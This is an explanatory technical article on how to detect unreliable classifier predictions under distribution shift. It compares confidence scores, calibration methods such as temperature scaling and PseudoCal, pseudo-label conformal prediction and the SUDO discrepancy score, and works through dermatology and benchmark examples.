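# Detecting unreliable predictions under distribution shift: discrepancy scores versus confidence

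## What makes a prediction unreliable on shifted data?

A machine-learning model usually makes more mistakes on data that differ from its training data, a difference that researchers call distribution shift. The new data often come without labels, so researchers cannot count the mistakes. They try to find them with two families of methods. A confidence score is computed from the model's output for one input and should be higher when the prediction is correct. To compute a discrepancy score, researchers assign provisional labels to the new data, train further models with those labels and measure how much the results differ.

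In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou et al. (2021) trained a classifier to sort images of skin lesions into benign and malignant. The training data came from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopy images (close-ups taken through a magnifying instrument). On held-out images from the same collection, the classifier's AUC was 0.92. The AUC is the chance that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On 440 photographs from Stanford's clinics, typically taken with a smartphone from about six inches away, the AUC fell to 0.65. At the decision threshold carried over from the HAM10000 data, the classifier caught 4% of the malignant lesions in these photographs (roughly four of 98), compared with 68% on the HAM10000 test set.

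Daneshjou and colleagues could measure all this because a pathologist had examined every lesion. If a clinic had photographs but no diagnoses, its staff would see mostly low scores, which a good classifier would also produce in a clinic with few cancers. The labelled images used to build the classifier are the source data, and the clinic's unlabelled photographs are the target data.

### Three kinds of shift

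Write X for the input (the photograph) and Y for the label (benign or malignant). *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) names three fundamental ways in which their distribution can change:

- The inputs change. P(X) moves while P(Y|X), the probability of each label for a given input, stays put. A hospital replaces its scanner, and the same disease now appears in images of a different texture. The usual name is covariate shift.
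- The class proportions change. P(Y) moves while P(X|Y) stays put. One hospital sees more melanoma than another, and melanoma looks the same in both. This goes by label shift, prior shift or prevalence shift.
- The relation between input and label changes. P(Y|X) itself moves, which is called concept shift. A hospital revises its treatment protocol, and patients with the same features now have different outcomes.

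Different kinds of shift make predictions unreliable in different ways. In a pure input shift, the relationship between images and their correct labels stays the same, but the model has learned it only for the kinds of images it was trained on. Teledermatology is a typical case. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2026) describes how submitted photographs differ from the training images in lighting, angle, distance, focus and framing, and how models often misclassify them as a result.

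A change in class proportions distorts the model's probabilities by a calculable amount. Suppose 20% of lesions at the source clinic are malignant, and the model correctly gives one lesion a 50% chance of malignancy, or odds of 1 to 1. At a clinic where only 5% are malignant, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by (0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.20/0.80), or about 0.21, so the correct probability for the same photograph is 17%. The ranking of lesions from most to least suspicious does not change.

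When concept shift changes only P(Y|X), the unlabelled target images have the same distribution as source images, so no computation on them can reveal the change. Every method that works without target labels therefore relies on the assumption, explicitly or implicitly, that the relation between input and label has stayed roughly the same.

These categories are hard to separate in practice. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts differences between scanners as covariate shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) puts differences in imaging equipment in a fourth category, in which P(Y) stays fixed and P(X|Y) varies, because the disease produces the image. It also points out that real shifts can combine several types, in which case a remedy for only one type fails.

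It is also hard to guess which kind of shift is causing the errors. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) tested a skin-condition model on 2,500 cases from Stanford, a source new to the model. The model did about as well on photographs taken by patients, which might seem the likelier source of error, as on those taken by clinicians. Patients had taken the photographs in about a quarter of the cases, and the right diagnosis was among the model's top three for 71% to 74% of cases in both groups. The mix of conditions mattered more. Skin infections, for example, were more common at Stanford than in the development data. When the researchers subsampled the Stanford cases to match the development mix, accuracy rose by 10.0 percentage points on clinicians' photographs and by 8.4 on patients'.

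### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

"Is the model reliable here?" can mean at least four things, and a method that works for one may be useless for the others.

Detecting a shift in the data requires no labels. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses statistical tests to compare incoming images with a reference set, then classifies any shift it finds as prevalence shift, covariate shift or a mixture. But a classifier's predictions can still be correct on shifted data. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, trained a tumour classifier on tissue images and tested it on 85,054 images from a hospital absent from the training set. Its accuracy was still about 0.85. A perfect shift detector would have marked all of those images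 as new, including some 72,000 that the classifier got right. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that much work on out-of-distribution detection promises to catch a classifier's failures but tests only whether a method can spot outliers.

Estimating accuracy on the whole target dataset is a different task from detecting which individual predictions are unreliable. A hospital can use an estimate of 85% to decide whether to switch the model on, but not to decide which patients to call back.

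A confidence score is a natural way to flag individual predictions as unreliable. The most common score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the classifier assigns to its top class. A hospital using selective prediction, for example, picks a threshold, accepts the model's answer when the score reaches it, and passes every other case to a person.

The remaining task is to flag a group of predictions, for example by checking whether the lesions that scored between 0.4 and 0.5 are nearly all benign or a mix of benign and malignant. Kiyasseh and colleagues introduced pseudo-label discrepancy (SUDO), which works at this level. It relies on pseudo-labels, provisional labels given to unlabelled examples without knowing the true ones. A flag shows that a group is mixed, but not which of its members the model got wrong.

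### A risk-coverage curve by hand

Researchers test a score on data whose true labels they know. All the measures below need those labels, so a clinic cannot compute them on images it has no diagnoses for.

Here are six predictions from an imaginary classifier, sorted from most to least confident. Four are correct and two are wrong.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
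|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | correct | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 2/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 0.90 | correct | 3/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 0.80 | correct | 4/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.70 | correct | 5/6 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 6/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |

Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. At a threshold of 0.80, the model answers four cases and gets one wrong, so the selective risk is 1/4. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the general form of selective risk as E[ℓ·g] / E[g], where g is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one. The loss ℓ is usually 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, but it can be a finer-grained measure.

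The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area under it is the AURC, where lower is better. With six cases, the simplest estimate of the AURC is the average of the selective-risk column, which is (0 + 0.500 + 0.333 + 0.250 + 0.200 + 0.333) / 6 = 0.269.

That number is hard to interpret on its own, because a more accurate model gets a lower AURC even if its confidence is no better at picking out errors. Excess AURC is meant to correct for this by subtracting the lowest AURC that the same predictions could have had. A perfect ordering would put the four correct cases first, giving risks of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 and 2/6, which average 0.089. The excess is 0.269 − 0.089, or 0.181 when calculated from the unrounded values. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the same gap between actual and perfect ordering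 separately at each level of coverage, and find that it widens as the shift gets stronger.

Failure AUROC is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and it does not measure accuracy. It also differs from the AUC in the skin-lesion case, which compared malignant lesions with benign ones. Four correct and two wrong predictions make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The error at 0.95 has lower confidence than one correct prediction, and the error at 0.60 has lower confidence than all four, so five pairs are in the right order and the failure AUROC is 5/8, or 0.625.

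If the two errors move to third and fifth place, the failure AUROC is still 5/8, but the AURC drops from 0.269 to 0.219. This happens because selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of accepted cases, so an error in second place makes up half of the accepted cases when it enters and still has a large effect for several rows. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) regard this as a defect. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found that AURC gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446 in all, caused this result, and the images behind such errors were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled.

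Their replacement, AUGRC, is the area under a curve of generalized risk, which counts accepted errors as a share of all cases, including the rejected ones. It also has a closed form:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For the six predictions this is 0.375 × 4/6 × 2/6 + ½ × (2/6)² = 0.139, and moving the errors to third and fifth place leaves it unchanged. (Averaging the last column of the table gives 0.167. The formula corresponds to joining the points with straight lines from zero, and with thousands of cases the two agree.)

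Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scoring methods on five of Traub and colleagues' six datasets. Jaeger and colleagues had recommended AURC as the main measure in 2022, but Jaeger co-authored Traub and colleagues' case against it in 2024. They also argue that excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although it is meant to remove that dependence. The field has not settled on a successor, and Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still use excess AURC as their primary measure and report AUGRC beside it.

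### Ranking and calibration

Unlike the measures so far, which use only the order of the confidence values, calibration depends on the values themselves. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence t, a fraction t is correct. For example, 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, weighted by bin size. With the three most confident of the six predictions in one bin and the other three in a second, mean confidence is 0.943 in the upper bin and 0.700 in the lower, while two thirds of the predictions in each are correct. The gaps are 0.277 and 0.033, so the ECE is 0.155. The classifier is overconfident in both bins, and more so in the upper one.

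A confidence score can rank predictions well without giving accurate probabilities, and vice versa. Suppose the classifier had given all six predictions a confidence of 2/3. Four of the six are correct, so calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero, but the score cannot separate errors from correct predictions. Now suppose it had given 0.99 to the four correct predictions and 0.98 to the two wrong ones. A threshold between the two values removes every error and the excess AURC is zero, but the ECE is high, at 0.32.

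The Brier score mixes the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The original six predictions score 0.234 (Jaeger and colleagues sum over all classes, which doubles the figure when there are two). The constant score of 2/3 does better, at 0.222, even though it catches no errors. Choosing an error-detection score by its Brier score would therefore favor the wrong one here.

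Improving calibration therefore does not necessarily help to find errors. Moving each of the six confidences halfway towards 0.5 lowers the ECE, computed with the same two bins, from 0.155 to 0.061. The order of the cases does not change, so the AURC is still 0.269. Rabanser and Papernot make the general point that recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change which cases are accepted at each level of coverage.

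Jaeger and colleagues conclude that filtering out errors requires ranking but not calibration, since one can set the threshold on labelled validation data to meet a target such as "at most 5% errors". This holds as long as the validation data resemble the target data. In their own test on corrupted images, such guarantees began to fail. The skin-lesion classifier still ranked lesions in Stanford's photographs better than chance, with an AUC of 0.65, but its old threshold missed nearly every cancer.

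Discrimination and calibration often worsen together. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a system on 5,000 ultrasound images and applied it unchanged to 614 images from another collection. The AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.787 and the ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190. Coverage also fell. They had set the uncertainty threshold so that half of the source images would pass, but on the new collection the system sent 83.7% of cases to a radiologist.

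## How do confidence scores work, and can they be recalibrated without new labels?

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The usual confidence scores all come from these numbers:

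- The maximum softmax probability is the largest p_k.
- The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest.
- Entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when the classes share it equally, so low entropy means high confidence.
- The raw-logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, with no softmax.

Suppose a classifier sorts skin lesions into melanoma, mole and keratosis (a harmless growth). Photograph A gets the logits 3, 1 and 1, and photograph B gets 3, 2 and −2. For A, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 25.52, gives the probabilities 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The same steps for B give 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The classifier predicts melanoma for both, but which prediction looks safer depends on the confidence score used.

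| Score | A | B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.787 | 0.727 | A |
| Margin | 0.680 | 0.460 | A |
| Entropy | 0.666 | 0.610 | B |
| Raw-logit margin | 2 | 1 | A |
| Maximum softmax probability after halving all logits | 0.576 | 0.592 | B |

Entropy favors B because the classifier has practically ruled out keratosis there, while for A it leaves both alternatives open.

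The last row is more troubling because halving every logit reverses the order of the two photographs without changing any prediction. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) explain in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that the maximum softmax probability depends on the gaps between the top logit and all the others, and that the scale of the logits determines how much each gap counts. All the gaps count when the logits are small, but only the smallest matters when they are large, so the score then ranks cases as the raw-logit margin does. On a toy problem with four classes, they multiplied one classifier's logits by factors from 0.1 to 4 and got a different risk-coverage curve each time, although the classifier's accuracy never changed. The raw-logit margin ranks cases in the same order under any such scaling, which is their main argument for it.

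With two classes, such as benign and malignant, all four scores rank the cases identically, and rescaling does not change that ranking. This is because each score depends only on the raw-logit margin m. The maximum softmax probability, for example, equals 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

### Averaging several predictions

All these scores come from one pass through one network. Other methods make several predictions for the same input and average the probabilities, so disagreement among the predictions lowers the confidence.

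A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks of the same kind, each trained from different random starting weights. If three networks give a lesion a 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20 chance of malignancy, the average is 0.71, well below the first two predictions.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, so each pass uses a different set of units and gives a slightly different answer.

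Test-time augmentation runs the same network on several altered versions of an image, for instance flipped, rotated, cropped or brightened. This shows how sensitive the prediction is to those particular changes, so flipping a tissue image doesn't test how the network handles a different stain.

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for both training and prediction, while the other two methods multiply only the compute needed for prediction. All three can miss errors that come from the training data. If rulers appeared mostly beside malignant lesions in the training photographs, every member of an ensemble may learn to associate rulers with cancer, and they will then give the same wrong answer.

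### Why a network can stay confident far from its training data

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1. A lesion classifier given a photograph of a shoe must therefore still divide all the probability among melanoma, mole and keratosis, and the formula doesn't require an even split.

The toy problem of Liang and colleagues shows a more specific reason. Its four classes are clouds of points around the corners of a square, each corner at distance 1 from the origin. The classifier is linear, so a point's logits grow in proportion to its distance from the origin. At the centre of the first class the logits are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the maximum softmax probability is 0.53. Ten times as far out in the same direction, they are 10, 0, −10 and 0, and the probability is above 0.9999. No training data lies near that second point, and the classifier is more confident there only because the point is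 further from the boundaries between classes. Using the raw logits instead of the softmax does not help, because the margin between the two largest logits also grows, from 1 to 10. Many deep networks extrapolate similarly, because with common activation functions they become linear far enough out along any straight line.

Training can also worsen calibration. The standard loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test loss rose while the test error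 rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was becoming more accurate but worse calibrated. In the paper's tests, deeper and wider networks also had a higher ECE.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them pictures of letters. None of the digit labels could be correct, but most of the methods they tried still produced many confident predictions.

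### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularized the standard remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. Researchers choose T after training by minimizing the average of −ln p over a labelled calibration set, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Correct predictions push T down, because greater confidence reduces their loss, and wrong predictions push it up.

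Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the temperature is easy to fit and has a single best value as long as the calibration set contains at least one error. If the set contains no errors, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model fully certain of every prediction. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

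Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for each photograph, but it can change how different photographs rank by confidence, though only when there are more than two classes. For example, halving the logits of A and B, which is temperature scaling with T = 2, swapped their ranking. Recalibration can therefore slightly change which errors a threshold catches.

Calibration on source data improved greatly. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 0.055 to 0.019 for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They explicitly assumed that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

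A temperature fitted on source data can leave a model overconfident on target data. Suppose a two-class model gives every case a raw-logit margin of 4, and so a confidence of 0.98, but is right on only 90% of source cases. Fitting the temperature on source data gives T = 1.82, which lowers the confidence to 0.90, matching the accuracy. Now suppose the margins are the same on the target data but accuracy is 70%. The correct temperature there is 4.72, but it can't be determined from the source data alone, so confidence stays at 0.90.

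Ovadia and colleagues documented this failure on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 16 types of image distortion at five intensities each. Temperatures fitted on source data worked well for slight distortions, but the ECE rose steeply as the distortion increased. Ensembles did best at the stronger levels, and most of their benefit came from the first five members. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium to strong shift, so the ensembles' benefit did not come simply from having more parameters. On a dataset of advertising clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no recalibration.

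*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large pretrained models for satellite images. For one of them, under heavy simulated cloud, a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE), which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly.

Artificial clouds and blur may not affect a model the way a new scanner does. So in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts. The images included mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides with different staining. Ensembles were again better calibrated than single models. Classifiers that started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, were also better calibrated.

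For single models, they also added unrelated photographs of textures when fitting the temperature, about one for every ten calibration images. This improved calibration under shift on all the datasets, even the medical ones, which look nothing like the texture photographs. The extra images presumably push the temperature up, which would also explain why calibration on source data sometimes got worse. With ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse, and fitting an ordinary temperature for each member before averaging worked better.

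According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current vision models tend to be underconfident on familiar data, and their ECE can fall on distorted images. This is partly luck, because accuracy drops towards a confidence that was previously too low. Advice from 2017 to lower a network's confidence can therefore be wrong for a current one.

Another option is to change how the model is trained. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes a method that filters fine detail out of training images, on the theory that shifts mostly affect it. The method cut a measure of calibration error by 40% on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals. It needs no target data, but a hospital that has bought a finished model cannot use it.

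### PseudoCal: fitting a temperature on blended images

None of these methods uses the target data. *Pseudo-Calibration* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the temperature from unlabelled target images, which a hospital usually has plenty of.

If target labels were available, one could fit the temperature T directly on the target images. The loss from correct predictions would pull T down, and the loss from wrong predictions would pull it up. Any other labelled set with a similar balance of right and wrong predictions should therefore give a similar temperature, even if its images or labels are not real.

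Using the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels for such a set works badly, because every prediction then counts as correct and the best temperature is zero. In one test, with a model adapted from photographs to clip art, this raised the ECE from 0.098 to 0.470. Keeping only selected pseudo-labels lowered it only to 0.454.

PseudoCal creates the missing errors by blending images:

1. Run the model on all the target images and record its predictions as pseudo-labels.
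2. Pair up images that have different pseudo-labels, and blend each pair pixel by pixel, with 65% of one image and 35% of the other.
3. Label each blend with the pseudo-label of its main image, the one that contributes 65%.
4. Run the model on the blends. Some predictions match these labels and others do not.
5. Fit a temperature on the blends and apply it to the real target images.

The reasoning relies on the cluster assumption that images of one class lie close together and most errors happen near the boundaries between classes. If blending in 35% of another image changes the prediction, the main image was probably near a boundary, so its pseudo-label is more likely to be wrong. In the two-class example above, if 70% of the blends kept their label and the margins stayed at 4, the fit would give the correct temperature of 4.72.

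The 65% matters because the blends produce too many errors nearer to 50% and too few nearer to 100%. Values between 60% and 80% gave the best results. Pairing images with the same pseudo-label also failed, giving an ECE of 0.254 on the clip-art task, compared with 0.015 for the full method.

Hu and colleagues tested PseudoCal on models that developers had already adapted to the target domain using its unlabelled images. The table gives the ECE on four collections of everyday objects, averaged over six adaptation methods. TransCal, an earlier approach, gives more weight to source images that resemble the target images. The last row shows the ECE when the temperature is fitted using the true target labels, which is the best result that could be expected from any single temperature.

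| Method | Office-Home | Office-31 | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.171 | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.126 |
| Temperature from source labels | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.127 | 0.092 |
| TransCal | 0.103 | 0.070 | 0.072 | 0.177 |
| Ensemble | 0.132 | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| PseudoCal | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| Temperature from true target labels | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

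PseudoCal has the lowest error of the label-free methods in every column, but its error is still two to four times that of calibration with true labels. It can work even when most pseudo-labels are wrong. A model moved from ImageNet photographs to sketches was right on only 34% of the sketches, and PseudoCal reduced its ECE from 0.347 to 0.084. For another model, with 22% accuracy on the same sketches, ECE fell only from 0.589 to 0.478.

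The method makes calibration worse when the model's accuracy is too low. Hu and colleagues applied it to one model at several stages of training. It halved the ECE when accuracy was 37%, but raised it from 0.077 to 0.349 when accuracy was 11%. It can also make a well-calibrated model slightly worse, as on one part of Office-31, where the ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.066.

None of PseudoCal's test datasets was medical, and the cluster assumption may be weaker in medicine. If a new scanner shifts images of one disease deep into the region that the model associates with another, blending in 35% of a different image will often leave the wrong prediction unchanged. PseudoCal then counts the error as a correct prediction and sets the temperature too low. Hospitals would most like to find these confident errors, but PseudoCal cannot identify them because it outputs one temperature for the whole dataset.

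### Prediction sets from pseudo-labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of correcting the probability of one answer. It aims to include the true label in that set at a chosen rate, such as 80%. Researchers call this rate coverage, but the word has an unrelated meaning in selective prediction, so "hit rate" is a safer name.

The method needs a score for how badly a label fits an image. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the highest logit among the other labels minus the label's own logit. Photograph B has logits of 3 for melanoma, 2 for mole and −2 for keratosis, so their scores are −1, 1 and 5. Barring ties, the predicted label has a negative score and every other label has a positive one.

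One first computes the score of the true label for each of n labelled calibration images and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, so about 80% of the scores do not exceed it. The prediction set for a new image contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. If the calibration images and the new image come from the same distribution, the set includes the true label at least 80% of the time on average.

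Under distribution shift the guarantee no longer holds, and a hospital without target labels might use the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels instead. If the predicted labels for four target photographs score −4, −2, −1 and −0.5, the rule above sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest score, −0.5. The set for photograph B then contains only melanoma. A photograph whose predicted label scored −0.2 would get an empty set.

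Every predicted label has a negative score, so the threshold is negative too, and no prediction set can contain more than one label. The hit rate therefore cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. About 80% of the sets contain one label and the rest are empty, however strong the shift.

To address this, Siahkali and colleagues replace the pseudo-label with a random label wherever the classifier is uncertain. Suppose the fourth photograph, the least certain one, gets a random label that scores 1.5. The threshold rises to 1.5, and the set for photograph B now includes both melanoma and mole. The set for photograph A still includes only melanoma, because its two alternatives both score 2.

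To decide which labels count as uncertain, they try a range of entropy cut-offs on source data, which has true labels. They keep the highest cut-off at which the sets still reach the desired hit rate, because this randomizes the fewest labels. They then apply it to the target images and compute the threshold from those images. If the shift raises the entropy of the target images, more labels become random and the sets grow.

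The next table gives the hit rate for four shifts, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The target hit rate was 80%. The first three shifts combine noise with changes of contrast, brightness and position. The fourth, CIFAR-10.1, is a separately collected set of photographs with the same classes as CIFAR-10.

| Threshold from | CIFAR-10, medium shift | CIFAR-100, mild shift | Handwritten digits, strong shift | CIFAR-10.1 |
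|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 51.5% (0.86) | 75.4% (4.52) | 23.9% (0.41) | 66.2% (0.89) |
| Plain pseudo-labels | 49.5% (0.80) | 42.0% (0.80) | 33.4% (0.80) | 62.5% (0.80) |
| Partly random pseudo-labels | 90.9% (3.84) | 93.1% (15.23) | 52.5% (2.27) | 91.8% (2.32) |
| True target labels | 79.8% (2.34) | 79.6% (5.76) | 80.3% (5.52) | 80.1% (1.35) |

Plain pseudo-labels usually did worse than ignoring the target data. Randomizing them restored the hit rate in three of the four cases, but made the sets larger than necessary. When the goal was a 90% hit rate, the sets for distorted ImageNet pictures contained 508 of the 1,000 labels on average, too many to be useful. A random label out of 1,000 nearly always fits very poorly, so it raises the threshold a lot.

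The results on digits are more worrying. As the shift went from fairly strong to strong, the sets shrank from 2.65 labels to 2.27, while the number needed for an 80% hit rate grew from 3.18 to 5.52. This would be expected if the network grew more confident as the images got worse. The remedy uses entropy to identify doubtful images, so it has the same weakness as confidence scores far from the training data.

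Siahkali and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For plain pseudo-labels,

hit rate ≥ (desired rate) − L − c × d

Here L is a loss on source data that counts 1 for each misclassified image and a fraction for each correctly classified image whose raw-logit margin is below 1. The distance d is how far, on average, the images of each class have to move to turn the source distribution into the target distribution, and c is the most the margin can change per unit of distance. Randomizing uncertain labels never lowers the hit rate, and it adds another term to the bound.

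The bound assumes that the class proportions are the same in source and target data and that the images of each class have moved only a limited distance. The first assumption fails for a clinic where 5% of lesions are malignant instead of 20%, although an extra term in the bound can account for the difference. Even when both assumptions hold, the guaranteed hit rate is much lower than the desired one. For CIFAR-100 under the mild shift, a version of the bound that uses the loss on target images guarantees 17% with plain pseudo-labels and 36% with randomizing, while the measured hit rates were 42% and 93%.

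As with PseudoCal, the pseudo-labels change the scale but not the ranking. When Siahkali and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that all methods reached exactly 80% coverage, the average set sizes from partly random pseudo-labels and from true labels differed by at most 0.01 labels. Both methods apply a threshold to the same raw-logit margins, and those margins alone determine which images get larger sets.

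## How is the pseudo-label discrepancy score computed?

Researchers can also use pseudo-labels to test a model's predictions instead of rescaling its confidence. In SUDO, the model's scores are used only to sort the target data into groups. Researchers then train one classifier with a group labeled class 0 and another with the same group labeled class 1, and compare how well the two perform on data with known labels.

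### From scores to a discrepancy

Suppose a clinic wants to check a skin-lesion classifier on its own unlabelled photographs. Benign is class 0 and malignant is class 1. The clinic also needs labelled source images, split into a training part and a held-out part. The procedure of Kiyasseh and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on all the target photographs and record its score for each, which is the stated probability of malignancy.
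2. Cut the range of scores into intervals, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
3. Draw the same number of photographs, m, at random from each interval.
4. Label all the photographs drawn from one interval as benign. Add m source training images that are truly malignant, and train a new classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. Measure the AUC of this new classifier on the held-out source images, which include both classes. Call it AUC₀.
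6. Label the same photographs as malignant, add m source training images that are truly benign, train another classifier and test it on the same held-out images. Call the result AUC₁.

Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, write the score for each interval as

SUDO = AUC₀ − AUC₁

Here are two intervals with invented figures:

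| Interval | AUC₀ (labelled benign) | AUC₁ (labelled malignant) | SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | +0.02 |

In the first interval, the label "benign" gives a much better classifier, so the photographs are probably benign. With the label "malignant", both classes would then consist of benign lesions, and the classifier would have little to learn from. In the second interval, both labels work about equally well, which suggests a mixture of benign and malignant lesions. Both classifiers use the same photographs, so the choice of sample does not explain the difference between their AUCs.

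SUDO is positive when class 0 is more likely and negative when class 1 is more likely. Its absolute value indicates class contamination, the mixing of true classes within the group. A large absolute value means that one class dominates, but the predictions can still be wrong. If the interval from 0 to 0.1 had a SUDO of −0.25, most of its lesions would be malignant, and the deployed classifier would have missed them. A clinic therefore has to compare the sign of SUDO with the predicted class.

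### Why mixed groups give a small difference

Suppose a share π of the photographs in an interval show malignant lesions. When all of them are labeled "benign", the new classifier learns to separate them from a group that is 100% malignant, so the two groups' malignant shares differ by 1 − π. When all of them are labeled "malignant", the comparison group is 0% malignant and the gap is π. An interval with 10% malignant lesions has gaps of 0.9 and 0.1, while an even mixture has two gaps of 0.5.

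A smaller gap makes learning harder. For a classifier trained to maximize AUC on two such groups, *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives an upper bound on how far its error can exceed that of the best available classifier. The bound is inversely proportional to the gap, so halving the gap doubles the bound.

With unlimited data, however, the size of the gap would not matter. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a proof that maximizing AUC on contaminated groups gives the same classifier as maximizing it on clean ones. Both results assume that the groups differ only in class mix, which is not true under distribution shift. Still, they suggest that SUDO can measure degrees of contamination partly because its training sets are small.

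A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each image has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the means of the two classes are a distance of 2 apart. The new classifier ranks images by their position along the line that joins the means of its two training groups. Its AUC is then about

Φ(√2 × g / √(g² + 50/m))

where g is the gap, m is the number of images in each group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without any distribution shift, this gives the following values of SUDO:

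| Malignant share in the interval | m = 50 | m = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

With 5,000 photographs, an interval that is 20% malignant looks almost as mixed as an even split, because both classifiers have enough data to find nearly the right direction. Real data may behave differently, since SUDO tracked the share of tumours when Kiyasseh and colleagues drew 1,000 tissue images from each interval. But a cut-off chosen for one sample size may well be wrong for another.

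### Choosing the intervals and the sample size

Kiyasseh and colleagues adapted both choices to each dataset:

| Target data | Intervals | Range of scores | Sample per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, DeepDerm model | 10 | 0 to 1 | 10 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 model | 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 50 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 11 | 0.10 to 0.75 | 1,000 |
| Product reviews | 10 | 0 to 1 | 50, or 10 for an overconfident model |
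| Cancer patients' notes without labels | 10 | 0 to 1, finer below 0.40 | 500 up to 0.45, 100 above |

The researchers narrowed the range when scores were concentrated. For the tissue images, this meant that the model's most confident predictions, those below 0.10 or above 0.75, had no SUDO value.

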